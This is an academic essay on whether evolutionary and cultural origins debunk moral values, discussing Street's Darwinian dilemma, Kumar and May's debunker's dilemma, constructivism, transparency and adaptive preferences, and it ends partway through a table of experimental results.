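Street's global argument applies to nearly all our values, so it gives us no reason to trust one favored value more than another. Many people want a narrower argument, one that counts the history of a purity rule against that rule but lets them keep their belief that cruelty is wrong. Selective debunkers think this is possible because they hold that only some origins discredit a value. Kahane doubted it in the paper that set out the causal and epistemic premises. He thought evolutionary arguments, if they work at all, must overturn much of what we believe about value. Whether he was right depends on what makes an origin discrediting.

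### Defective processes and unneeded facts

In *Process Debunking and Ethics*, Nichols (2014) distinguishes process debunking from best-explanation debunking. Process debunkers try to show that a person's belief is unjustified because a defective psychological process, such as wishful thinking, produced it. Best-explanation debunkers argue instead that we have no reason to accept a belief because we can explain why people hold it without supposing that it is true.

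In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, Kumar and May (2019) describe process debunking with much the same two premises as Kahane's argument, but they specify that the targeted beliefs must rest mainly on the defective process. In ethics, a process is usually defective if it is a poor indicator of right and wrong.

The simple form of best-explanation debunking is hard to use selectively. A debunker who asks only whether explaining a value requires it to be true will probably get the same answer for honesty as for the purity norm. The test may also be too strict. Tomorrow's sunrise does not help explain why people now believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, but the belief is justified. A defender of the test can reply that the earth's rotation explains both the belief and the sunrise, and that nothing similar connects our values with independent truths about value. Kumar and May regard it as controversial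 whether a belief becomes unjustified when we learn that its truth is not needed to explain it.

The philosopher Derek Leben has worked on a more selective version. Leben, in *When Psychology Undermines [Moral and Religious] Beliefs*, gives four conditions that together undermine a belief: it rests on an intuition, a psychological mechanism explains the intuition, the mechanism is unreliable for forming beliefs of that kind, and any other evidence for the belief is rationalization. Leben and Jonathon Hricko later made rationalization central to their defense of best-explanation debunking. On their view, a belief loses its support if the best explanation of the reasons a person gives for it is that the person is rationalizing. Their model was Joshua Greene's attack on deontology, the family of moral theories that hold some acts wrong even when they have better consequences. Greene holds that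 deontologists react emotionally first and construct their theories afterwards.

Unlike a history of the population, this version can distinguish between people who hold the same value. Suppose an elder says that sharing food with someone who has handled a corpse is wrong because it spreads illness. A villager points out that the dead man died in a fall and that the handler has washed. The elder then says that sharing the food offends the dead. When the villager answers that too, the elder finds a third reason and is as confident as ever. His reasons are probably not what sustains his belief. If a woman would give up her loyalty to her family if her reasons for it failed, her loyalty does depend on those reasons, even if she finds it just as easy to feel.

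The charge of rationalization needs evidence, though. In a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, have sex once, use protection and suffer no harm. Many people condemn them anyway, and Greene treats this reaction as an unreliable aversion to incest. But Kumar and May cite an experiment in which most participants did not believe that such acts were harmless, so people who mentioned harm may have been giving their real reasons. Peter Railton suggests that the intuition responds to the harm that incest regularly causes, which Julie and Mark avoided by luck.

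### What a value does, and for whom

We can use some genealogies to criticize a value without asking whether it is true. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan has argued that we can ask what our ways of representing the world do, as well as whether they are accurate. Matthieu Queloz has studied genealogies that trace ideas to the practical needs they meet. Suppose the priests in the village charge a fee for the rite that cleanses people who have handled a corpse. Disgust may explain why the rule is easy to learn, while the fees help explain why nobody relaxes it. A villager who learns about the fees can complain that the rule benefits the priests at her expense, and her complaint does not depend on any theory of moral truth.

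Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's work to argue that majority coalitions have controlled human bands since at least the early Middle Paleolithic. On this account, the coalitions deliberately shaped moral norms to promote the common good and imposed them by force, so individuals did not choose norms the way models of cultural evolution assume. Evolved preferences would have affected the norms mostly through what the people in power wanted. Norms that frustrated many people's impulses would have been less stable, because people were more likely to resist them.

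If Cofnas is right, power may explain the spread of some values that we would otherwise attribute to their fit with the mind. These values could have served different people depending on who imposed them. A rule that most of a band imposed on a few bullies served nearly everyone, but a rule just as common and easy to remember could have come from a king and served only him.

Functional genealogies can also vindicate a value, and Queloz gives much of his attention to cases where they do. One is Bernard Williams's account of truthfulness. Nobody can be everywhere at once, so people need information that others have. They therefore need one another to take care to get things right and to say what they believe. Learning this history gives us no reason to care less about truthfulness, because we still need these things from one another.

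A cognitively favored value could pass the same test. Perhaps people find it easy to feel that they should return favors, and returning favors also helps strangers cooperate. The value's fit with the mind would help explain why it spread, while its function would give people a reason to keep it. But usefulness vindicates a value only if we approve of what it is useful for. Hostility toward outsiders may have helped some groups win wars, and few people would count that in its favor. Usefulness is more relevant to whether people who know what a value does would endorse it, and does not show that the value is correct independently of our attitudes.

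### The dispute over universal benevolence

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use selective debunking to try to settle a problem that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the dualism of practical reason. Sidgwick found two principles self-evident. Rational egoism requires each of us to act in our own best interests, and universal benevolence requires us to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. The two conflict whenever a person could do more good by making a sacrifice, and Sidgwick never found a way to reconcile them.

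De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that natural selection explains why egoism seems right to us but cannot explain why anyone would care equally about complete strangers. Belief in universal benevolence must therefore come from our capacity to reason, as higher mathematics does. They think that an intuition has the highest possible reliability when it meets three conditions:

- Careful reflection leads people to find it self-evident.
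- Other careful thinkers have come to it independently.
- No plausible explanation attributes it to evolution or another process that does not track the truth.

For evidence of independent agreement, they cite versions of the Golden Rule in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist traditions.

Cofnas replies that the Golden Rule is a different principle, since it concerns people rather than all sentient beings and does not ask anyone to maximize the good. He also doubts that most of these traditions regard it as the essence of morality. The sage Hillel told a would-be convert that the whole Torah came down to not doing to others what you hate. But a search of classic rabbinic literature found 80 passages that declare one of 15 things, including the sabbath and putting fringes on garments, equal to the whole Torah or to all the commandments. The Confucian Mencius called the philosopher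 Mozi a "beast" for teaching that we should care about everyone alike.

The Golden Rule's appearance in so many places also has a simple explanation. Moral teachers who wanted people to behave better could use empathy by asking them to imagine themselves in someone else's position, and teachers who understood basic human psychology could think of this independently. If that is what happened, the Golden Rule may itself be a cognitively favored value.

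The larger disagreement is about how good an explanation has to be to debunk a moral belief. Cofnas argues that nearly all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are "how-possibly" explanations, which combine known causes with speculation about the initial conditions. Street's comparison with infant-killing lions is an example. There is some evidence that male chimpanzees routinely kill infants, so humans may have inherited a similar tendency, yet no society approves of acting on it. If how-possibly explanations do not debunk beliefs, evolution gives us no reason to reject egoism, but if they do, a critic could debunk universal benevolence too just by finding one for it.

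Cofnas looks to Britain in the late eighteenth century, where Jeremy Bentham formulated the principle of utility. Empathy evolved because it led people to help their relatives and partners. People tend to favor their own group when they face disease, scarcity or physical danger, and to be more open to outsiders when they feel safe. Britain was unusually rich and secure, and trade gave its people a selfish reason to value foreigners. As their sympathies widened, philosophers who wanted to be consistent had to explain why concern should stop at humans. Bentham observed that a grown horse is more rational than a newborn baby, so rationality could not be the reason. The capacity to suffer was a better criterion for concern, and animals have it too.

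This account is plausible but loose. Britain was also running an empire and a slave trade at the time, and Cofnas has to add that the resulting inconsistencies pushed people to reflect. He thinks that with a little imagination we can generally find such an explanation for any moral belief that realists consider immune to debunking. But a debunker who accepts such a low standard can no longer be selective, because nearly every value would be debunked.

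Cofnas supports the low standard with an appeal to parsimony. Some people who come close to death have visions of an afterlife. Scientists have plausible but not definitive explanations of these visions in terms of what happens in the brain, and he thinks this is enough to make a belief based on the visions unjustified. He argues that we should not add a radically new kind of thing to explain beliefs that known causes could explain. William FitzPatrick objects that parsimony is a virtue only if the world is in fact sparse, which is what realists and debunkers disagree about. Cofnas answers that whoever adds the extra things has to give independent grounds for them. He accepts that the argument applies only to moral facts that are not natural facts, so it challenges one kind of realism but gives no reason to doubt universal benevolence more than favoritism toward one's family.

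Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants that universal benevolence escapes debunking but argues that it gives no guidance by itself. The principle tells us to treat everyone's good impartially but not what anyone's good consists in, so we have to add a further belief, such as that suffering is bad. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, because creatures that enjoyed being injured would have had few descendants. If evolution discredits partiality, it should discredit this belief too. We would then be left with the claim that if anything is good for individuals, we should treat it impartially, which doesn't tell us to do anything. If we can defend the belief that suffering is bad despite its origin, the argument against partiality fails.

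De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, debunking gives none of them an advantage over the others, though one may still be true. Kahane compares this situation to that of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great and then learn that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them. They should not resume their disagreement, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great. Kahane's point seems right, and it means that universal benevolence can't be the only value that survives.

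Kahane also doubts that evolution explains egoism. Rational egoism tells people to promote only their own good, but selection probably favored people who also cared about their relatives and partners, so evolution may better explain why most people reject egoism. He warns against "just not so stories", his name for confident claims that evolution could never explain some belief. He notices that philosophers' opinions about which beliefs evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already held. Crisp (2025) continues the dispute in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. He treats utilitarian reasons as stable and egoism as vulnerable, but he relies on questions about personal identity as well as on evolution.

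### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May argue that every attempt to debunk a large class of moral beliefs faces the same problem, which they call the debunker's dilemma. If an influence on the beliefs is large, we usually have no good reason to think it distorts them, and if it clearly distorts them, it is usually too small to be their main basis.

Framing effects clearly distort moral judgment, but they are small. People sometimes judge a moral problem differently when the wording or order of the questions changes, though neither affects the right answer. But according to a meta-analysis that Kumar and May cite, about 80 percent of people's moral intuitions stay the same when the framing changes. The intuitions that do change tend to concern difficult cases about which people were already unsure, and Kumar and May know of no experiment in which rewording led people to approve of poisoning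 a coworker.

Evolution strongly influences our moral judgments, but we can't assume that it distorts them. Selection gave people concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty and reciprocity, and people form moral beliefs by responding to those concerns. Nobody forms them by asking what increases our fitness, which would be a mistake. Kumar and May offer the analogy of a child whose parent punishes her whenever the parent is angry. The parent's anger seems to have nothing to do with morality, but if the parent gets angry when people lie, steal and treat others unfairly, the punishments can teach the child something about right and wrong.

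A debunker's success may also depend on how the influence is described. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Greene explains this partly by our reaction to the use of muscular force, which seems morally irrelevant. But force makes much difference only when the person also acts, rather than failing to act, and intends the harm as a means. Together, force, action and intention resemble the legal notion of battery, so it is no longer obvious that we should ignore them.

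The dilemma arises because a large class of moral beliefs has many causes, some good and some bad. Kumar and May therefore recommend comparing two similar cases that a person judges differently. If the judgments differ mainly because of a morally irrelevant difference between the cases, the person is not justified in holding both judgments.

Kumar and May use the example of a study of parole decisions, in which judges granted parole to about 65 percent of applicants soon after a meal and to almost none just before one. If hunger explains the difference, the judges are not justified in treating the two groups differently. The study would support the conclusion that well-fed judges are too lenient just as well as the one people often draw, that hungry judges are too harsh. To know which judgment to change, someone has to decide which one they had more reason to believe in the first place. Kumar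 and May add that a single study is too little evidence for any debunking argument.

Cultural attraction complicates the claim that small influences don't matter. In the invented chain of retellings about family loyalty, each retelling moved the expected strength 20 percent of the way toward 7. A pull of only 2 percent would be hard to detect in any single retelling, but a hundred retellings would still cover about 87 percent of the distance to 7. An influence that barely affects one person's judgment can largely determine what a society comes to value.

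This does not fully save the debunker's argument. Even if a hundred small distortions shaped the value, a person at the end of the chain learned it from her parents, and that is not obviously a defective way to learn. The debunker has to argue that her parents' testimony is only as good as whatever shaped it. That is reasonable if nobody along the way checked the value against anything else, but much less reasonable if people repeatedly questioned it and kept it.

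### Purity, one's own group and returned favors

We can apply the dilemma to particular values by asking what the tendency behind each one responds to, and whether that feature matters morally.

Disgust is a response to signs of infection, among other things. In experiments on incidental disgust, researchers disgust participants with something unrelated to the moral question they then ask. This disgust clearly should not affect the answer, and it seems to have little effect. It sometimes makes judgments slightly harsher, but it doesn't turn approval into condemnation. A meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found a small effect, which was no longer significant after they corrected for publication bias.

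Purity norms usually involve disgust at what the norm forbids, and this disgust may have a much larger influence. Daniel Kelly argues that it is unreliable because it evolved to be oversensitive. Missing an infection is worse than avoiding a harmless meal, so disgust produces many false alarms. For illustration, suppose that 100 out of 10,000 contacts are dangerous, and that disgust responds to 95 percent of the dangerous contacts and 20 percent of the harmless ones. People will then feel disgust at 95 dangerous contacts and 1,980 harmless ones, so fewer than 5 percent of the contacts that disgust them are dangerous. They may still be wise to keep their distance, but they would be wrong to infer that someone who disgusts them has probably endangered anybody.

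Kumar and May reply that learning can tune disgust to other features. Many people are disgusted by cheating and hypocrisy, which matter morally, so we can't debunk every belief that involves disgust. But this defense doesn't protect the rule against eating with people who have handled a corpse, because the disgust there is a response to contact with the corpse. When there is no risk of infection, it is hard to see why that contact should make sharing a meal wrong. If disgust is the main reason people accept the rule, the rule is a good candidate for selective debunking. How much disgust helps such rules survive in a culture is a separate empirical question.

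People's tendency to favor their own group depends partly on who belongs to the group and partly on how threatened they feel. Cofnas takes this from Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who argue that natural selection shaped the tendency to track conditions that matter in competition between groups. Suppose a woman thinks her town should take in refugees, then changes her mind when she reads about a disease in a distant country that neither she nor the refugees have visited. The refugees' need and the town's ability to help have not changed. If the feeling of threat explains her change of mind, her two judgments are not both justified, but this does not show which one she should keep.

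If the refugees might carry the disease, the threat is relevant to what the town should do, but it wouldn't show that their suffering matters less than the townspeople's. Group membership can also stand for something else that matters. Kumar and May give the example of affirmative action, where skin color may seem to explain people's judgments when they are really responding to a history of mistreatment. Similarly, a person may favor her neighbors because they helped her through a flood or because she promised to help them. Those reasons still hold even if group membership itself doesn't matter, but they don't support favoring a member of her group whom she has never met.

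Cofnas also questions whether such tendencies explain moral beliefs at all. Natural selection might give each person an impulse to favor their own relatives, but that differs from the belief that everyone ought to favor theirs. A popular explanation of the incest taboo has the same problem. People supposedly evolved an aversion to sex with those they grew up with, but the taboo forbids everyone from having sex with a sibling, even one raised elsewhere. Cultural attraction might turn these impulses and aversions into moral beliefs, but the debunker would have to show how.

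We tend to return favors in response to being treated well, which seems to matter morally in a way that contact with a corpse does not. Kumar and May point out that if morality consists of rules that nobody could reasonably reject, it is no coincidence that a species that depended on cooperation came to accept some of them. Theories that emphasize virtues such as justice and loyalty also allow for our evolved concerns to match what is right. Returning favors is therefore the hardest of the three values to debunk, even though evolution may have influenced it as much as the others.

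Some debts of gratitude are more vulnerable to debunking than gratitude in general. People may feel obliged to a salesperson who gives them a free sample, and an official may feel obliged to someone who gives him an expensive watch. In both cases they feel obliged because they received a benefit, regardless of why it was given. If the official grants the giver a request he would have refused from a stranger, the watch explains the difference in treatment but doesn't justify it. A debunker could use such cases to criticize particular debts of gratitude without criticizing the general value.

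### Deciding what is morally relevant

These verdicts all depend on judgments about what matters morally. Kumar and May accept this, because psychological facts alone do not establish that a process is a bad guide to right and wrong. For example, to argue that racial bias has distorted beliefs about who deserves blame, we need the premise that race is irrelevant to blame. Kumar and May require only that such a premise be more plausible than the beliefs it is used to challenge.

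But the judgments we use as premises have origins too. We spared the value of returning favors because being helped seems morally relevant, yet natural selection would have led us to think so whether or not it was true. A global debunker will object that we have defended our tendency to value returning favors with a judgment that comes from the same tendency, which Koon's rule about independent evidence would forbid.

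Kumar and May answer, as Vavova did, that debunkers need moral assumptions too. They also aim to assess ordinary moral beliefs whether or not value realism is true, and they concede that evolution may be a special problem for people who think moral truths are entirely independent of how we think, feel and behave. For such a realist, selective debunking works only if the global argument fails. A constructivist can use it more freely, because on that view we can legitimately test some of our value judgments against others.

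The purity norm shows why the choice of premises matters. A critic who thinks that only harm or unfairness makes an act wrong will find it obvious that harmless contact with a corpse is morally irrelevant. But the villagers may think that purity matters in itself, and Haidt lists purity among the basic concerns on which cultures build their moralities. The villagers have no reason to accept the critic's premise. The critic can't defend it by pointing out that their view comes from disgust, because the premise was supposed to show that disgust is a bad guide.

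A consistency argument needs less agreement. Suppose the villagers refuse to eat with people who wash the dead but happily eat with butchers, who handle dead animals every day. If the villagers can't name a difference that they think matters, the critic can show that something is wrong with their judgments without first persuading them that only harm counts. But the villagers could become consistent by refusing to eat with butchers too, which is not what the critic hopes for. Cofnas illustrates this problem with an example borrowed from Kahane, in which a man feels compelled to count every blade of grass in his backyard. Nothing is special about his backyard, so consistency might lead him to count all the grass on earth.

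## The reply that shared values show reflective endorsement

The villagers who make their purity rule consistent by refusing to eat with butchers may still be wrong if there is a truth about purity. If there isn't, it is hard to say what more anyone could ask of them than to check their values against the facts and against one another. Defenders of widely shared values can use this thought to reply to the debunker. Suppose that people in many times and places come to value family loyalty, and that many of them hear good objections to it but most keep it anyway. They then probably endorse family loyalty on reflection, and that endorsement may be all the authority a value can have.

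Someone who gives this reply can accept that family loyalty would have become common because it is easy to feel, whether or not it was correct. They don't treat its popularity as evidence of an independent truth, and they claim authority for it only in the sense that people endorse it on reflection. Its fit with the mind is also less of a problem for them. For people deciding how to live, that fit is even a modest point in its favor, since they are more likely to keep to a value they can feel without effort.

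### Truth that depends on our attitudes

In her paper on the Darwinian dilemma, Street sketches but does not defend a constructivist theory on which this reply could be correct. On this theory, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge in reflective equilibrium that she has it. A person reaches reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her judgments and principles to one another until they cohere.

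Constructivists can accept whatever causal history of our values scientists arrive at. On their view, natural selection and many other causes, perhaps including cultural attraction, gave each of us many attitudes, and what is valuable depends on how those attitudes hold up when we examine them in light of one another. In Street's example, selection led us to think that breaking our bones is bad, and this judgment is true because it survives comparison with our other judgments. Constructivists can therefore explain why so much of what selection led us to value is valuable. Their explanation does not require our ancestors to have detected anything, since on Street's view nothing was valuable until living things began to value things.

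This does not make every common value correct. Street imagines a man who thinks that a person's membership in an out-group is a reason to treat that person worse. He is mistaken if he would not hold this judgment in reflective equilibrium. Suppose we add that he thinks suffering matters whoever suffers, resents it when other groups treat him as a lesser person, and defends his bias with the false claim that outsiders are dishonest. If he worked all this through, he would give up the bias. He is therefore wrong now, even if he never works it through and everyone he knows agrees with him.

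The bias in this example may have spread the same way family loyalty did, and it may be just as common. On a constructivist view, neither value got any authority from spreading. Each has authority only for people whose scrutiny it would survive. A debunker who shows only that a value spread because it suits the mind has not yet shown whether it would survive our scrutiny.

The theory has a consequence that many realists find unacceptable. Because the truth about a person's reasons depends on that person's own attitudes, someone who cared nothing for outsiders and would accept the same treatment from them might keep the bias in reflective equilibrium. The constructivist would then have to say that he is making no mistake. Street cites the philosopher David Lewis, who similarly accepted that even seasickness and petty sleaze would have counted as values for us, in at least one sense of the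 word, if we had been inclined to value them. A constructivist can answer that almost everyone has other attitudes that would challenge such a bias, but this is a guess about human psychology and may be false for some people.

### Prevalence, acquiescence and endorsement

The reply relies on the inference that if many people hold a value, they endorse it, which is easy to draw too quickly. A value is prevalent if many people live by it. People acquiesce in a value if they go along with it without supporting it, and they endorse it reflectively if they have kept it after considering it alongside the relevant facts and their other values.

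Suppose all 100 adults in the village refuse to eat with people who have handled a corpse. Of these, 45 privately think the rule is pointless but follow it because their neighbors would otherwise shun them, 40 have never thought about it, and 15 have listened to the objections and still accept it. A visitor who watched the villagers eat would conclude that everyone supports the rule, but only 15 of them reflectively endorse it. If the 45 would not change their minds, between 15 and 55 adults would endorse the rule after reflection, depending on what the 40 decided. The rule could last a long time, because each of the 45 sees 99 others obeying it and may suppose that most of them believe in it.

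Cultural attraction explains why a value is common, and it could produce the 40 people who have never thought about the rule even if no one endorsed it. Keeping a value is better evidence of endorsement when people know of an alternative, have heard objections to the value and could abandon it without losing much. If a parent has heard the reformer's case for treating all children alike and could follow it without losing her friends, her continued loyalty to her family is stronger evidence of endorsement than the 45 villagers' obedience.

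### Whether a value survives knowledge of its causes

Even the 15 villagers who endorse the rule may not know why it appeals to them. Korsgaard (1992) argues in her lectures *The Sources of Normativity* that this kind of ignorance matters. She asks what justifies the claims that morality makes on us, which she calls the normative question. Early in the lectures, she considers the suggestion, associated with Bernard Mandeville, that politicians invented virtue to keep people under control.

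Korsgaard allows that Mandeville's account could reasonably explain how moral practices began. She also denies that being invented makes something unreal, since moral standards could exist simply because people believe in them and act on them. But she objects that we would not stay committed to morality if we believed his explanation. Morality sometimes requires people to give up what they want most, and nobody would do that just because a politician wanted to keep them in line. Korsgaard calls the requirement behind this objection transparency. A value is transparent if people can know what it is and why it moves them, and still think they are justified in acting on it.

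The purity rule may well fail this test. A villager might learn that disgust makes the rule easy to accept and that the priests' fees keep it strict, but neither fact is a reason to obey it. Family loyalty seems likely to do better. A father can believe that he loves his daughter partly because he descends from people who loved their children, and still find her welfare just as worth pursuing.

The question whether a value survives this knowledge can be about whether people still feel the value's pull or about whether they still have reason to act on it. The answers can differ. The villager's disgust may last for years after she decides it is no reason to avoid anyone, and a tired or discouraged person might lose a commitment he had good reason to keep. Korsgaard is asking about justification, so a survey of what people still feel could not settle whether a value meets her requirement.

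Korsgaard also argues that we have to test each impulse separately before we treat it as a reason. Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and John Stuart Mill all used a method she calls reflective endorsement. They first explained what in human nature makes people moral, and then asked whether people have reason, all things considered, to accept morality's claims. In the lecture "The Authority of Reflection", she objects that the claim on us at any moment comes from a particular motive or impulse, not from the general disposition behind it. Suppose a hospital director wants to hire his unqualified son as a surgeon. He may have excellent reasons to be glad that he is a loyal father, and he may know exactly where his loyalty came from, but he still has to ask whether he can endorse acting on it here.

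Transparency is not enough to give a value authority. A man could accept everything scientists have written about hostility to outsiders and stay as hostile as before. His bias would still fail Street's test if it conflicted with enough of his other judgments. We can find such conflicts by comparing our values with one another. Learning what caused a value can show whether it depended on our not knowing its causes.

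### Values formed under constraint

People can also come to value something because they could not have had anything else. The social theorist Jon Elster calls preferences that have adjusted to what is available "adaptive preferences", and illustrates them with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He was criticizing the utilitarian idea that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, a policy that keeps him from eating them does him no harm by this measure, although he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them.

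Not everyone who comes to want what they can get has an adaptive preference in this sense. A Stoic may decide that she will be happier if she stops wanting wealth, and train herself to stop. She knows what she is doing and why, whereas the fox does not notice that his failure to reach the grapes has changed his opinion of them. On one account, adaptive preferences are suspect because this influence is hidden, so people have not decided on them for themselves. If so, adaptive preferences fail for much the same reason as values that can't survive transparency.

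Adaptive preferences suggest a second test, which is whether people would keep a value if they had other options. Suppose a woman lives where there are no pensions, no police and no courts that would listen to her. Her relatives are her only protection, and she firmly believes that family comes first. She may believe this because the value is easy to feel, or because she depends on her relatives and would find it painful to doubt that she owes them everything. If her granddaughters still put family first after they have pensions and a working court, this is some evidence that constraint was not the main cause of the value. If they stop, the grandmother's loyalty looks more like a preference she adapted to her lack of options.

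The evidence would be imperfect in either case. The granddaughters live under constraints of their own, such as employers who expect them to move from city to city, and their weaker loyalty might be an adaptation to those. People's preferences always reflect some constraint, however wide their options. The test works better as a comparison, in which we trust a value more if it persists across several quite different sets of options.

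### Whether a desire can be debunked

The fox in the fable may come to believe, falsely, that the grapes are sour, or he may just stop wanting them, which involves no mistake about the grapes. Many values seem closer to the second case. A mother may want her children to do well for their own sake without having a view about what parents in general owe theirs. Because a desire is neither true nor false, it is unclear how a debunker could object that the process behind it failed to track the truth.

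Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, argues that learning where a desire or emotion came from can make it less rational to have. A woman learns that she fears lizards because researchers planted a false memory in her. A man learns that he wants to dance like a chicken because an entertainer hypnotized him at a party. In both cases the discovery seems to count against the fear or desire, much as a similar discovery would count against a belief.

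Schechter explains this by saying when each kind of mental state is fitting, or roughly, correct. A belief is fitting if it is true, and a fear is fitting only if there is some danger. Information about a state's origin debunks it by helping to rule out any satisfying explanation of how the person could have come to have a fitting state of that kind. The implanted memory debunks the woman's fear because it leaves no good explanation of how she could have come to fear something really dangerous, as there would be if a venomous lizard had bitten her.

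This account applies easily to some desires. If a man wants to take a medicine only because he wants to get well, his desire is fitting only if the medicine would help. The account is harder to apply to desires for things as ends in themselves, which Schechter calls ultimate desires. Philosophers who follow Hume hold that these desires can't be rational or irrational. If these philosophers are right, nothing about the origin of an ultimate desire could debunk it, and much of family loyalty would be safe from debunking.

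Schechter's account is compatible with the Humean view, but he doubts the view is true. He finds it irrational to have an ultimate desire to build the fourth-largest ball of twine on the East Coast and keep it in fourth place. He also thinks that learning about the hypnosis would debunk the man's desire to dance like a chicken even if he wanted to do it for no further reason. Schechter tentatively suggests that an ultimate desire is fitting only if it is authentically the person's own or they have ratified it, and perhaps only if satisfying it would not seriously harm them.

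This proposal would bring the debunking of desires very close to the test of transparency. Suppose the man learns about the hypnosis, thinks it over for a month, and finds that he still wants to dance like a chicken and is glad that he does. It is then hard to insist that the desire is not his. Learning about the hypnosis gave him a reason to ask whether he stood behind the desire, and he has found that he does. Likewise, a mother who knows the history of her loyalty to her children and still embraces it stands behind that loyalty.

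Schechter adds that this condition must not count everything we acquire through testimony or training as unfitting. This matters for cultural values because nearly everyone learns family loyalty from other people. A debunker who treats upbringing as a kind of hypnosis therefore has to explain what the two have in common. An upbringing that punishes every question may have a lot in common with hypnosis, but one in which parents explain their values and allow argument has much less.

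A debunker could instead adopt another proposal that Schechter mentions, on which a desire is fitting only if its object is good. Debunking a desire would then require showing that we have no good explanation of how we came to want what is good. A realist would face Street's dilemma about desires too. A constructivist would again answer that what is good for us depends partly on what we want and would go on wanting. So whether the mother's loyalty can be debunked depends more on what would make it fitting than on whether it is a desire or a belief.

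### Contaminated tools

All of these tests rely on reflection, and the debunker can ask why we should trust it. Street raises this problem for realists who deny that selection had any relation to evaluative truth. Such a realist might say that reflection has corrected our values. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but she argues that people can examine some of their value judgments only by holding others fixed, at least for the moment. If most of our original judgments were mistaken, then so were the judgments we used to examine them. Street compares the result to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

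The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a philosopher's summary of a recent dissertation, makes a similar objection to realists who rely on coherence. If people begin with judgments that favor their own group and permit aggression under threat, making those judgments more coherent may only produce a more consistent distortion.

Suppose, for example, that a person judges that outsiders deserve less help, and also that need matters equally wherever someone comes from. She resolves the conflict by giving up the judgment she holds less strongly. If she holds the first with a strength of 4 and the second with a strength of 6, she gives up her bias. Now suppose that she grew up hearing stories about dangerous foreigners, which are easy to remember and repeat, and that they raised the strength of the first judgment to 8. She then gives up her concern for needy outsiders. She is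 equally consistent in both cases, and she cannot tell from the procedure that the stories decided the outcome.

A realist has to say that at least one of these outcomes is mistaken, and that she could not discover which by making her judgments more coherent. Scientists also test judgments against other judgments, but Street thinks they are in a better position because they have no reason to regard most of their initial factual judgments as off track.

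The same example troubles constructivists less. They don't think there is an independent truth for the original judgments to miss, so they have no reason to call those judgments contaminated merely because selection or culture produced them. Schechter's reading of Street helps explain the difference. He thinks her argument depends on whether we can explain how our value judgments come to be reliable, and that the evolutionary story mostly draws attention to the realist's lack of an explanation. Constructivists can explain that our judgments are often correct because what makes them correct is built from our own attitudes.

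But constructivists can't ignore the stories about foreigners. Most people do not think that a consideration deserves more weight because it is easier to remember. If the woman shares this view and would discount the stories once she noticed their effect, she has misjudged what she would accept in reflective equilibrium. A cognitively favored value is especially likely to benefit from this error, because cases that support it come to mind quickly when a person examines it. She might therefore keep such a value after an hour of honest reflection, but give it up if she also talked to people who remember different cases. The values people report after some thought are only an estimate of the values they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, and the estimate will tend to overstate their support for cognitively favored values.

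### Turning the dilemma on antirealists

Some critics argue that constructivists and other antirealists are no safer than realists. Street considers one version of this charge, that antirealists must have relied on their own evolved value judgments to reach their theory about value, so if those judgments are contaminated, the theory is too. She replies by imagining an alien investigator who has the concept of value but values entirely different things. The alien could consider the same arguments, including the Darwinian dilemma, and reach the same theory, so the theory doesn't depend on valuing what humans value.

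The reply assumes that the alien agrees with us about what counts as a good reason to believe something. Street acknowledges that this is a complication, because she thinks her dilemma also applies to realism about reasons for belief. Her reply therefore protects antirealism about practical reasons only if we can take some standards of argument for granted.

In *Medusa's Gaze Reflected*, Graber (2012) argues that antirealists face a Darwinian dilemma of their own. Value judgments could have helped our ancestors survive only if they responded to the right features of the world. Someone who felt called upon to help people at random, for instance, would have gained little from it. If antirealists can't say what the right features are, then only realists can explain why value judgments were useful. If they can, and the features are ordinary nonevaluative ones, then on Graber's view they have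 supplied the natural facts that some realists need to reduce evaluative facts to natural ones.

Street's account of how value judgments helped our ancestors seems to commit her to the second option. She separates the ability to notice that someone has helped us from the tendency to feel that help calls for help in return. The ability responds to an ordinary fact, and the tendency links that fact to a useful response. Graber is right that Street needs to say which features mattered, and this distinction lets her do so.

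Graber's argument may not help the realist, because the feature that prompts a judgment need not be what makes the judgment true. Contact with a corpse prompts the villagers to judge that sharing a meal is wrong, and some people judge that a person deserves less because that person is a foreigner. If every such feature counted as an evaluative fact, the purity rule and the bias would both be correct. Realists who want to reduce value to natural facts have to identify which features matter, and Street would say that they can do so only by consulting their existing values. Graber's argument gives them candidates but no way to choose among them that is independent of our attitudes.

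### How people respond to learning a belief's causes

*When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, by Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, reports five experiments on how people respond when they learn why they hold a belief. The participants were American adults recruited online. In the first four experiments, they read about a man named Michael who learns a scientific explanation for one of his beliefs, and they rated how his confidence in it should change. The seven-point scale ran from −3 to 3, where a positive number meant that he should become more confident.

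The first experiment had 173 participants. Each read about Michael, who has his brain scanned while he expresses one scientific, religious or moral belief, such as that there is a God or that killing an innocent person is wrong. Michael later reads about the brain region that was active. Some participants learned that activity there usually accompanies true beliefs, and others that it usually accompanies false ones. A third group learned only that it accompanies beliefs on the same subject as Michael's, which the researchers had intended as neutral information.

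The second experiment, with 107 participants, compared a brain region working normally with one working abnormally. The third, with 258, extended the comparison to explanations from genetics, cognitive psychology and child development. In the fourth, 196 participants considered Michael's belief in God. The researchers varied whether the brain activity behind the belief was common or rare, and separately whether that activity came from a system doing what it evolved to do or from a defect.

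| Experiment | What Michael learned about his belief | Average recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The brain activity usually goes with true beliefs | +1.36 |
| 1 | The brain activity goes with beliefs on this subject | +0.83 |
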